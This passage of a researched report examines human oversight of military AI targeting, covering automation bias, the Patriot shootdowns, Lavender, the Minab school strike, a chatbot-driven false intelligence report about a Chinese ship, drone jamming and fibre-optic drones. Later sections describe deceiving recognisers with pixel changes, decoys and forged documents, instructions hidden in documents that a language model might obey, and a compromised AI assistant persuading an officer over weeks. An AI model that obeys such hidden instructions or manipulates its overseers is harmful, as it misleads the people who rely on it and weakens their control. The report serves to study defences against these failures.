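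The reviewer can still be useful despite this. The average weights all errors equally, but an army may reasonably accept missing many depots to avoid striking one school. The experiments also didn't include an enemy trying to deceive the machines.

Serving officers are largely missing from this research. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed the attitudes of officers studying at American war colleges toward AI-assisted weapons and found that they may support a technology they do not trust. The Air Force's DASH experiments involved military staff, but the published results cover only the speed and quality of plans. No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often serving officers catch a wrong target recommendation.

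### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

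The British inquiry into the Tornado found a chain of faults. The classification rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal did not reach the battery, probably because of an electrical failure. The battery was also waiting for its communications equipment, so it was poorly connected to other units that might have recognised the jet. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

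In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It described the crews' operation of the system as largely automatic and called for more operator oversight. Crews trusted the system partly as a matter of policy, adopted because a ballistic missile leaves little time to question it. An interface that showed how uncertain a classification was might have helped, but the Army would also have had to teach crews that they were allowed to hesitate.

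### Lavender and the army's reply

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender, software that they said the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the Gaza war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from an early check of a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

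*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the outlet's description of staff as a "rubber stamp" for the software. The Israeli army disputes this, saying that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. It also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

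No outside body has been able to inspect the system or the army's records, so the 20-second checks and the 10 percent error rate remain claims by anonymous insiders. Both accounts describe software that organised information about people and analysts who were supposed to verify it, but they conflict over what the analysts did. Staff may seldom perform independent checks even if a rule requires them. If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, and 20 seconds per person would hardly be enough to find them.

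### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, in the progressive American outlet Common Dreams, says that preliminary findings reported in early March attributed the Tomahawk missile strike to outdated targeting information.

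The role of AI is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The investigation, which began in March, has stayed secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's report in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, The Straits Times cited unnamed sources who said that officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since, although both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence act contain language meant to force its release.

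Keating leaves Maven's role an open question. Maven may have put forward the school by itself, or it may have passed on an entry that analysts had made years before. The remedy depends on which happened. If the entry was old, an officer using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake, and the fault lies with whoever should have updated the entry. If Maven ranked the building highly and staff took the ranking as proof that someone had checked it, the fault lies partly in how people used the software.

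Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This could catch an outdated photograph, because software can compare dates more reliably than a tired officer, but it cannot detect that a building's use has changed since the newest picture. No public test shows how much the added review has helped.

### The Chinese ship

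In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Everything known about it comes from their anonymous sources, who numbered four according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

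The mistake began at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, where an analyst had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and asked a chatbot about it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

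Commanders treated the report like any other and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, but one source said the episode "almost started a war".

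CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has said which checks the report passed through before reaching the boarding party, or whether the analyst knew about the error. It is also unclear what prompted officials to look again, and therefore whether a routine procedure or one person's suspicion stopped the operation.

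Supporters of human command can fairly point out that people stopped the boarding by going back to the evidence. An automated chain from chatbot to boarding order would not have included that check. Critics can point out that the analyst was also a human in the loop and passed the error on, as did everyone who read the report before the final check. Several officers approved the operation, but if they all read the same report and none saw the intelligence behind it, their agreement added almost nothing to the analyst's judgement.

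The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because a formatted intelligence report looks more like the work of an analyst who weighed the sources than a chatbot's answer on a screen does. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who helped run the war game comparing experts with language models, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and to see less of the sources.

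One caught error is weak evidence of how often people catch such errors. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. Mistakes that nobody notices don't make the news, so the public record could look the same whether reviewers stopped nine false reports in ten or only one.

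Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. No official findings on the ship seem to have appeared since.

### Fourteen minutes for each target

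Reviewers need time to go back to the evidence. Central Command's 1,000 targets in 24 hours averaged one every 86 seconds, but the headquarters has not said how many teams shared the work. If there were ten, which is purely an assumption, each target would get

(10 × 24 × 60) / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

This assumes that all ten teams work around the clock. If half of them are asleep at any time, the figure drops to 7.2 minutes.

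In 14 minutes, a team could open the newest photograph of a building, check its date and look for signs of a school, such as a playground. It would not have time to wait for a new satellite picture or to call a specialist on the town. If a thorough check takes two hours, 1,000 checks take 2,000 team-hours, so Central Command would need about 83 teams on duty 24 hours a day.

The teams don't need to give every target equal time. If 900 targets, such as radars on empty hilltops, take five minutes each, the same ten teams have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. That would be a much better use of the day, but it depends on someone sorting the targets correctly. A school that an old database lists as a military building might get only five minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war, which would leave the teams less to do on the day but give the evidence more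 time to go out of date.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI speeds up, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The arithmetic supports their concern at the pace of that first day, but it is a weaker argument against human review in general, because commanders can strike fewer targets or assign more reviewers.

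### Remedies and how well they work

The ship case most directly supports giving people access to the underlying evidence, which is different from an explanation the model writes for its own answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that such explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran experiments with 731 people, many of them solving mazes, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check.

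This suggests showing the latest dated photograph next to a target recommendation, rather than a paragraph explaining the model's confidence, and linking the claim about the ship's cargo to the relevant line in the manifest. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either approach with military staff.

A reviewer can also decide before seeing the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and others that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

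Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment decided first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Officers who decide first therefore need some safeguard against deferring to the machine. The software could record the officer's assessment and send every disagreement with the machine to a second officer, who would see the photographs and both assessments but not which one came from the machine. This would take more time, and no published military trial shows whether it works.

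Showing people a machine's level of confidence has had mixed results. In a flight simulator, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who also saw the aid's changing level of confidence were better at judging when to trust it and stalled less often. In a later experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and two colleagues found that a confidence score helped people decide when to trust the model but did not make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. The effect on accuracy depends largely on whether the person has information that the model lacks.

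When a system reports 90 percent confidence, it should also be right nine times in ten, and its makers can check this only on past cases. Even then, the model may confidently and correctly label an old photograph of a barracks when the building has since become a school. The officer needs to know what the building is used for today, which the model's confidence in that label doesn't measure.

There is better evidence for drills with planted errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the risk entirely. Airports use a related method, inserting images of fake weapons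 into X-rays of real bags so that screeners regularly have something to find.

An army could do the same in exercises by adding a school with an outdated military label to every few hundred targets and counting how many the staff catch. This would give it the missing figure for c. It could also count how many good targets the staff reject, because staff who learn that the exercise contains traps may start to reject everything doubtful. Planted errors should stay out of live operations unless ordinary software makes it impossible for one to reach a weapon.

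Accountability may also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having ten people approve a report can weaken that accountability, because each can assume that another has read the sources. According to Hindustan Times, one source told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

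### Loss of skill

All these remedies assume that reviewers can still do the work themselves. A photo interpreter who has only ever confirmed a machine's labels may not recognise a disguised launcher, and will have no independent opinion to check the label against.

The clearest recent warning that using AI may weaken people's own skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop.

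Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots still read the instruments and handled the controls well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, especially if they tended to let their minds wander while the automation flew. Target analysts might similarly still be able to spot a tank but lose the habit of asking why it is there.

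The obvious remedy for lost skill is to practise without AI. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. A targeting staff could build part of its target list by hand in each exercise, then compare its errors with those of the software. No one knows how much practice would be enough, because researchers have measured the loss of skill far more often than they have tested ways to prevent it.

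Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops must learn when not to delegate a decision to a machine, instead of defaulting to its judgement (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon division managing education on the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised.

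The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had found risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. But without monitoring, the Pentagon will not learn how often its software is wrong in the field, or how many of those mistakes its officers catch.

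## Whether human control makes a system easier or harder to attack

An officer can stop a drone from hitting a school only if the drone still receives her order. The control link that carries it is also among the easiest parts of the system to attack, because an enemy can jam it without knowing anything about the drone's software. A drone that steers itself has no link to jam, but it depends entirely on a model that an enemy may be able to deceive. In Ukraine, both sides have tried three responses to jamming: radio that resists it, software that takes over for the final approach, and a cable that replaces the radio.

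### Jam-resistant radio

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels in open air. At the drone, the jammer's signal is stronger than the pilot's by a factor of

J = (P_jammer / P_pilot) × (d_pilot / d_jammer)²

where P is the power of each transmitter and d is its distance from the drone. If the two have equal power, and the pilot is 10 kilometres away while the jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger. The pilot's position gets worse as the drone approaches its target, since jammers usually stand close to whatever they protect.

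With frequency hopping, the pilot's transmitter and the drone switch channels many times a second in a secret order they share. A jammer without that order has to spread its power over every channel. With 100 channels, the jammer loses its advantage in the example. It regains that advantage when the drone gets within 500 metres, where the jammer's signal is again four times stronger than the pilot's.

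Widening the range of frequencies also helps. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes this change in first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. In 2023 they mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front still do not cover the whole range. Many drones also switched from analogue to digital video. Anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency could watch the analogue video and see what the drone was about to hit.

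These gains may not last. An Estonian team's carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

Satellite links are harder to jam. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the Starlink satellite network as almost impossible to jam. But Russian forces effectively lost access to Starlink, which Lee considers a turning point. A force that steers its drones through a commercial network can lose control of them if an enemy attacks or if the company cuts off its access.

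Nobody has published hit rates for the three methods under the same conditions, but two separate counts give a rough overall rate. Ukraine's defence minister claimed 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). According to Molloy, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in all. That is about one successful strike for every three drones. The true rate for single-use drones is probably lower, because reusable bomber drones carried out some of the strikes.

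*Drone Wars*, an article in a British politician's newsletter, The Reset, similarly says that about 30 percent of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, wrote that 43 percent of its missions hit their target, or 20 to 30 percent counting those it had to decline. These figures don't separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes.

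### Software for the final approach

Many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video, and software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails in the last seconds. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls this quite useful because pilots often lose the signal just before impact. The lock also helps when nobody is jamming the signal. For example, the Hornet attack drone communicates through Starlink and can lose its connection when a steep dive turns its antenna away from the satellites.

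*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that reach supply roads up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it doesn't give a starting figure or the number of misses.

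Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also tested products from seven companies. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and attacked it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that six passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. This is a low standard, because a drone that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing. The ministry mentions no decoys or smoke in the test. A headline in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* cites a Forbes claim of an 80 percent hit rate for AI drones, but adds that human pilots are still better.

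A drone that locks onto a target chosen by its pilot gives an enemy fewer ways to deceive it than a drone that finds its own targets. The pilot has already decided that the object is a truck, so painting it to look like a bus achieves nothing. The enemy has to make the software lose the truck or follow something else, and has only a few seconds to do it. The longer a drone flies without human control, the more it has to recognise for itself, and the more useful the patches and decoys that fool recognition software become.

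### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends video through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies, so it needs no radio and the pilot stays in control until impact. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region and came to depend on a single supply road. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, and says the drones contributed. The single road also made the vehicles easy to find, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the cable.

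These drones now reach 30 to 40 kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says Russian developers have reportedly used some as relay stations for other drones, extending range to 60 kilometres. Defenders can still try to detect the drones with radar or microphones, stop them with physical barriers, or shoot them down.

Price has become the main drawback of fibre-optic cable. Good cable now costs nearly $30 a kilometre, up from about $4, according to UA.News' *Rosja uzyskała przewagę nad Ukrainą w zakresie zakupów światłowodów do dronów*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000, so some makers prefer wireless control or a Starlink terminal at about $300. Demand from data centres is also pushing up the price of fibre.

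A basic radio FPV drone costs as little as $350. This comparison assumes that a fibre drone costs the same apart from its cable, and that 80 percent of fibre drones hit their target. At the old cable price, each hit with 30 kilometres of cable cost about $590, so radio drones were cheaper per hit only if more than 60 percent of them hit. Each fibre hit now costs about $1,690, so radio drones are cheaper per hit if more than 21 percent of them hit. On these assumptions, fibre makes sense only where jamming is very heavy or the target is worth much more than the drone. The calculation leaves out pilots' time, which favours fibre because its pilots fly fewer wasted missions.

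Sources disagree on whether Russia or Ukraine relies more on fibre-optic cable for its drones. The Kyiv Independent says Russia does, while StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) says 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones use it, but names no source for these figures.

### What a drone should do when the link fails

Designers have to choose how a drone will respond to a lost signal before it takes off, and an enemy who learns the rule can exploit it. If the drone always flies home, a jammer can send every drone home, and the enemy can follow one back to its pilot. If it always attacks something, a jammer can make it attack without human supervision, even over a town.

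A sensible rule for a drone that loses its signal depends on what a person had already decided. If no one has marked a target, the drone should try to regain the signal, for example by climbing, and then return by an indirect route or land in a chosen place. If the pilot has marked a target and the software is still tracking it, the drone can finish the attack. If the software loses the target, the drone should break off and not look for a similar target. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications were likewise not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

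Approval also goes out of date. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time, a truck moving at half the drone's speed travels 250 metres, perhaps into a crowd. The pilot may see the crowd but be unable to call off the attack. A short time limit on each approval reduces this danger, but it also prevents some strikes that would have succeeded.

The danger grows with distance. One specialist in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides towards an area, where it searches for its target alone. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could put friendly troops or civilians at risk. Ukraine has good reason to accept some of this risk on a road behind the front that carries mostly military traffic, but much less reason in a city.

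Engineers call a planned loss of functions "graceful degradation". In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that civilian industry has already proved many of the methods military software needs, but that armed forces still have to validate them under attack. They recommend trials of jamming-resistant links by 2027 and tests with real operators by 2030.

### The person as a second check

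While the link works, the person can catch deceptions that the machine misses. Suppose an enemy's attempts to pass off harmless vehicles as launchers fool a recogniser 20 percent of the time. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of these errors, the share of attempts that succeed is

0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.04

or 4 percent. If she catches only 30 percent, 14 percent succeed. Even a poor reviewer makes the enemy's task harder.

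The reviewer also rejects some correct reports, so whether she does more good than harm depends on how often the enemy attempts deception. Suppose she wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct reports, and the machine errs only when deceived. If the enemy attempts deception in 100 of 1,000 cases, the machine makes 20 errors. The good reviewer catches 16 of them but rejects 49 of the 980 correct reports. If both kinds of error count equally, she does more good than harm only when the enemy attempts deception in more than 29 percent of cases. For the poor reviewer, the threshold is 71 percent.

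The 80 percent has to be her success rate on the cases that have already fooled the machine. A test on ordinary errors may not measure this, because an enemy can choose deceptions that fool both her and the machine. The table uses invented catch rates for three kinds of attack, each of which fools the machine 20 percent of the time.

| Attack | Reviewer catches | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
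| Tiny changes to the pixels of an image | 95% | 1% |
| A good physical decoy | 30% | 14% |
| A well-forged document | 10% | 18% |

Tiny pixel changes can make a system label a bus as a launcher, but they hardly affect human vision, so a reviewer who looks at the photograph will see that the label is wrong. However, automation bias may lead her to accept the label without looking. Zhang and colleagues found that such pixel changes are the attack an enemy is least likely to manage in the field. An intruder who can edit the pixels can usually replace the whole picture with a real photograph of a launcher, which would fool the reviewer too.

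A good inflatable launcher with a heater inside has the shape and warmth that both people and software use to identify a real one, so a person looking at the same image as the software has little advantage. She does better with different evidence, such as last week's picture, which may show that the launcher has not moved and that no tracks lead to it. A radar that detects too little metal for a real launcher might help more than a second person would.

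Forged documents are the hardest case for a human reviewer. If a captured order describes a depot that does not exist, even an accurate summary will repeat the falsehood. Reading the original helps only if the forger made a mistake. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of military command systems, warns that AI-generated content is making reliable information harder to distinguish from noise. The remedy is to check the document against a source the forger does not control, such as an aerial photograph of the supposed depot. The reviewer will not obey an instruction hidden in a document, as a language model might, but she may never learn of it unless she compares the summary with the original.

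### Attacks on the operator

Adding a person to a system also gives an enemy someone to attack, and the most direct method is to kill the operator. Early in 2026, Ukrainian military sources said that Russian forces near Kostyantynivka were hunting drone operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A drone operator's transmitter can reveal his position, and a fibre-optic cable on the ground may lead back to him.

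Phishing tricks people into giving away access. In February 2025, Google reported that hackers linked to Russia had sent fake invitations to join groups on Signal, a messaging app widely used by Ukrainian soldiers. Accepting one linked the victim's account to a hacker's device. Another group of hackers imitated Kropyva, an app that Ukrainian forces use to direct artillery. An enemy with a stolen account can learn secrets and also send messages that appear to come from a trusted colleague.

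Attackers can also use forged voices and faces to deceive the people who control a system. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender on a Ukrainian news site, but it was crude and fooled few people. Two years later, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were faked. A junior officer who receives an urgent order in his general's voice faces much the same problem and has less time to think.

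An enemy can also overload the reviewer without deceiving her about any one thing. A crew that spends a minute on each alert can check 60 an hour. If the enemy triggers 240 an hour, the crew must either ignore three quarters of them or spend only 15 seconds on each. A run of false alarms can also lead people to expect that the next alarm will be false. Egypt repeatedly held exercises along the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and many Israeli officers mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

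Persuasion by AI is a newer way to attack the human in control. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. An officer with rules to follow and a superior to answer to may be harder to persuade than a potential donor, and he has no reason to debate with an enemy's chatbot. The finding matters more if an enemy compromises an AI assistant he already trusts, which could then argue for a poor plan over weeks of apparently helpful conversation.

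### Protecting the operator

Authenticating orders means officers don't have to judge whether a voice is real. If headquarters signs its orders digitally, an attacker who imitates the general perfectly still can't issue a valid order without the signing key. For spoken orders, both ends can hold matching lists of codes. The officer reads out a challenge, and the caller must give the matching reply. Units need a quick way to cancel stolen keys and lists, because neither method stops an intruder who has them.

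Two-person rules require two people to approve an action separately, as with the launch of American nuclear missiles. If a forger has a 10 percent chance of convincing each officer, and the two judge independently, the chance of convincing both is 1 percent. If both listen to the same forged call, the chance may remain close to 10 percent. The rule also delays more genuine orders. If each officer wrongly holds up 5 percent of them, the pair holds up almost 10 percent.

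Giving approvers separate sources of information matters more than adding approvers. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second approver would have been most useful if he had started from the manifest or a photograph of the deck.

When too many alarms arrive at once, crews need more staff and a way to sort the alarms. Software can group a hundred alerts from one radar into a single item, but an enemy may then hide a real attack in the group. Crews should also measure how many real alerts they miss as the total number of alerts rises, so that commanders know when to send help.

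### When nobody knows whether it was an attack

These precautions depend on someone recognising an attack. RAND Europe's five-scenario study for the British Foreign Office, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), warns that a state in a crisis may be unable to tell an attack on its AI from a malfunction, or to identify the attacker quickly.

Suppose a navy's AI stops detecting submarines during a crisis. If models of this kind break down by themselves in 2 percent of crises, and the rival would sabotage them in 1 percent, the chance that this failure is an attack is one in three. The navy cannot safely ignore a chance that high, but treating the failure as an attack would be a mistake two times in three. The navy also does not know either percentage with confidence. If it raises the alert level, the rival may not believe its explanation.

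RAND adds that non-state groups are gaining the ability to attack AI, which gives investigators more suspects. It is also concerned about entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces share communications. An attacker trying to disable a conventional headquarters might accidentally damage the network that carries nuclear orders, and the victim could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. Deterrence also suffers if allies and enemies believe a country's AI is easy to attack, because they may trust its defences less.

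The Atlantic Council's study for NATO also concludes that AI leaves more room for misperception, but it gives less weight to the risk of nuclear war. In its assessment, escalation would depend on the target, the damage and the number of dead, not on whether AI was involved. The two views are compatible if an AI failure kills people or cuts a nuclear link, because a government would then respond to the effect before it understood the cause. Both studies rely on scenarios, so they cannot show how often such a crisis would occur.

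A human commander gains time to investigate only if the force can work without the suspect system. RAND therefore calls for recovery plans and fallback options. It also recommends clear red lines, channels for talking to rivals, reviews after serious incidents and more information sharing between allies. For the navy in the example, a fallback might be older sonar displays and sailors who still practise reading them. They would detect fewer submarines than the AI, but the navy would not have to choose between escalating and having no way to detect submarines.

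### Designs that protect the system and keep people in command

The most promising designs use the link to the human briefly and make the decision sent over it hard to forge or apply beyond what was approved. A drone can fly most of its route alone, contact a pilot as it nears the target, and finish the attack after he has marked the target. If the flight takes 15 minutes and needs the pilot for two, he can in principle handle seven drones in turn. He also transmits for less time, which makes him harder to locate. However, the drones must not all arrive at once, and he cannot call off an attack in its last few seconds if jamming cuts the signal.

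The small verified program that rejects targets outside the approved area can also check that the order has a valid signature and has not expired. The checks take a fraction of a second, but writing the program and proving it correct takes money and specialist labour, and some drones will turn back from real targets because an approval expired.

Fibre-optic cable keeps a person in control of a drone until the end of its flight. At current prices, equipping 1,000 drones with 30 kilometres of cable each costs nearly a million dollars. An army could save the cable for missions where a mistake would be worst, such as in a town with heavy jamming, and use a target lock on open roads.

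Giving reviewers their own evidence mainly requires staff time. If a second officer spends five minutes checking each of 200 doubtful targets against pictures from a different sensor, the work takes about 17 hours, or roughly a full shift for two officers. Against decoys and forgeries, this is probably a better use of officers' time than having them sign a report that others have already approved.

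Missile defence may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, so human control depends on the limits that commanders set in advance. Narrow limits protect airliners but may let a missile through, while wide limits give an enemy more chances to trick the system into firing at the wrong target. Someone also has to keep adjusting the limits as ships and aircraft move.
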